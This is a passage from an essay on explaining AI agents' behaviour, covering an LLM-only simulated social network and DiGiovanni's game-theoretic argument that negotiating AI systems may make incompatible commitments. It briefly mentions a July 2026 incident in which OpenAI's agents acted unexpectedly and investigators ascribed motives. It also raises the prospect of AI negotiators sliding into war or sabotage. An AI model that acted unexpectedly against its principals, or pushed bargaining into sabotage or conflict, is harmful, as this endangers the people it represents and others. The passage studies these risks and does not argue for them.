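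On larger networks, the pattern of connections may matter more. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg (2025) built a simulated social network whose only users were language models that could post, repost and follow one another. Users gathered in like-minded groups and a few accounts got most of the attention, although no algorithm promoted provocative posts. Larooij and Törnberg suggest a feedback loop in which reposts bring new followers, who see and repost more of the same. This explanation is largely mechanistic, but Törnberg's objection applies to it too, since the models were trained on a great deal of text about how people behave on social media.

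Investigators still use mentalistic explanations when AI agents do something unexpected. Those who examined the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents described what the agents did partly in terms of motive.

### Bargaining without an equilibrium

Future AI systems may negotiate for companies or states, and failure to agree could lead to war or sabotage. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, argues in *Taboo "equilibrium"* that Nash equilibrium is a poor guide to what these systems would do. He assumes that each system acts through a program that can make binding commitments, including commitments that depend on the other side's program. He argues that they might still make incompatible demands.

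Suppose Ana's and Ben's systems are dividing 10 units, and each must commit to demanding 3 or 7. If both demand 3, they share the surplus equally. If both demand 7, they fight and lose everything.

| | Ben's system demands 3 | Ben's system demands 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's system demands 3** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Ana's system demands 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

Ben's system could avoid a fight by reading the program of Ana's system before committing. But Ana's system can anticipate this and add the clause "if Ben's system has looked, demand 7", which would leave Ben's system with 3. If Ben's system thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Ana's system will demand 3, it expects 5.6 from demanding 7 without looking, so it may prefer not to look. If Ana's system reasons the same way, both demand 7 and they fight.

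Ben's system could instead commit blindly to a program that demands 7 but falls back to 3 if the demands conflict. This fails for a similar reason, because Ana's system gains by demanding 7 from any program with such a fallback.

The last route doesn't require either system to observe the other. If both reason exactly alike, each can treat its own choice as determining the other's, and so make a fair demand. DiGiovanni replies that two systems can accept the same theory of rational choice and still differ in how they describe the problem, which evidence they notice and what shortcuts they take, so a fair demand from one wouldn't guarantee a fair demand from the other.

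He doesn't claim that conflict is inevitable. A more careful fallback might reduce the damage if it applied only when the other system would have made the same demand without it. Suppose Ben's system offers a fallback that replaces a fight with a settlement worth 1 to each side. If Ana's system demands more because the fallback exists, it doesn't get the settlement, so Ben's system can make the offer without inviting exploitation.

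DiGiovanni also considers three defences of equilibrium. The first is that rational systems can learn what to expect from each other's past behaviour, as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem suggests. He answers that earlier negotiations may have had lower stakes, and that the beliefs behind a system's past choices may have changed since. The second is that rational systems can predict each other by examining their own reasoning. He thinks this may work within groups of very similar systems, but that there could be several such groups. The third is that equilibrium fits observed behaviour. He replies that people often depart from it even in simple games.

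His most original point is that a system may have a reason to remain ignorant, because it may do worse if it learns too much before committing itself. Theories of learning, by contrast, explain how players could come to predict each other.

DiGiovanni therefore proposes modelling each system as a decision maker that is uncertain what the other will do. Researchers would ask which beliefs are plausible, for example because training favours them or because one division stands out as natural, and then which commitment looks best given those beliefs. This resembles Kadane and Larkey's advice to forecast an opponent. He also warns against relying on phrases such as "Ben doesn't want to be exploited" without explaining why a system would reason that way. He calls the accounts he wants "mechanistic explanations", but they are mentalistic in the sense used here, because they trace what each system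 believes and expects to gain.

The best defence of equilibrium starts with the fact that it can predict fights. The bargaining table has an equilibrium in which each system demands 7 with probability 0.4, so they fight 16 percent of the time. An analyst can also include the decision whether to look as a move in the game. Equilibrium limits what an analyst can predict more than beliefs alone do. By assuming the right beliefs, an analyst can justify any combination of demands in the table, and so predict a certain fight or no fight at all. An equilibrium forecast also remains correct if both sides read it and believe it.

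This defence is strongest where many copies of a few programs bargain repeatedly and their owners replace those that do badly, because selection could then correct mistaken beliefs even if no single program could. It is weakest for the case that worries DiGiovanni most, a single negotiation with very high stakes between systems that have never interacted. Equilibrium analysis is still useful there for checking whether either side would gain by breaking a proposed agreement, but estimating the probability of conflict requires evidence about the two systems.
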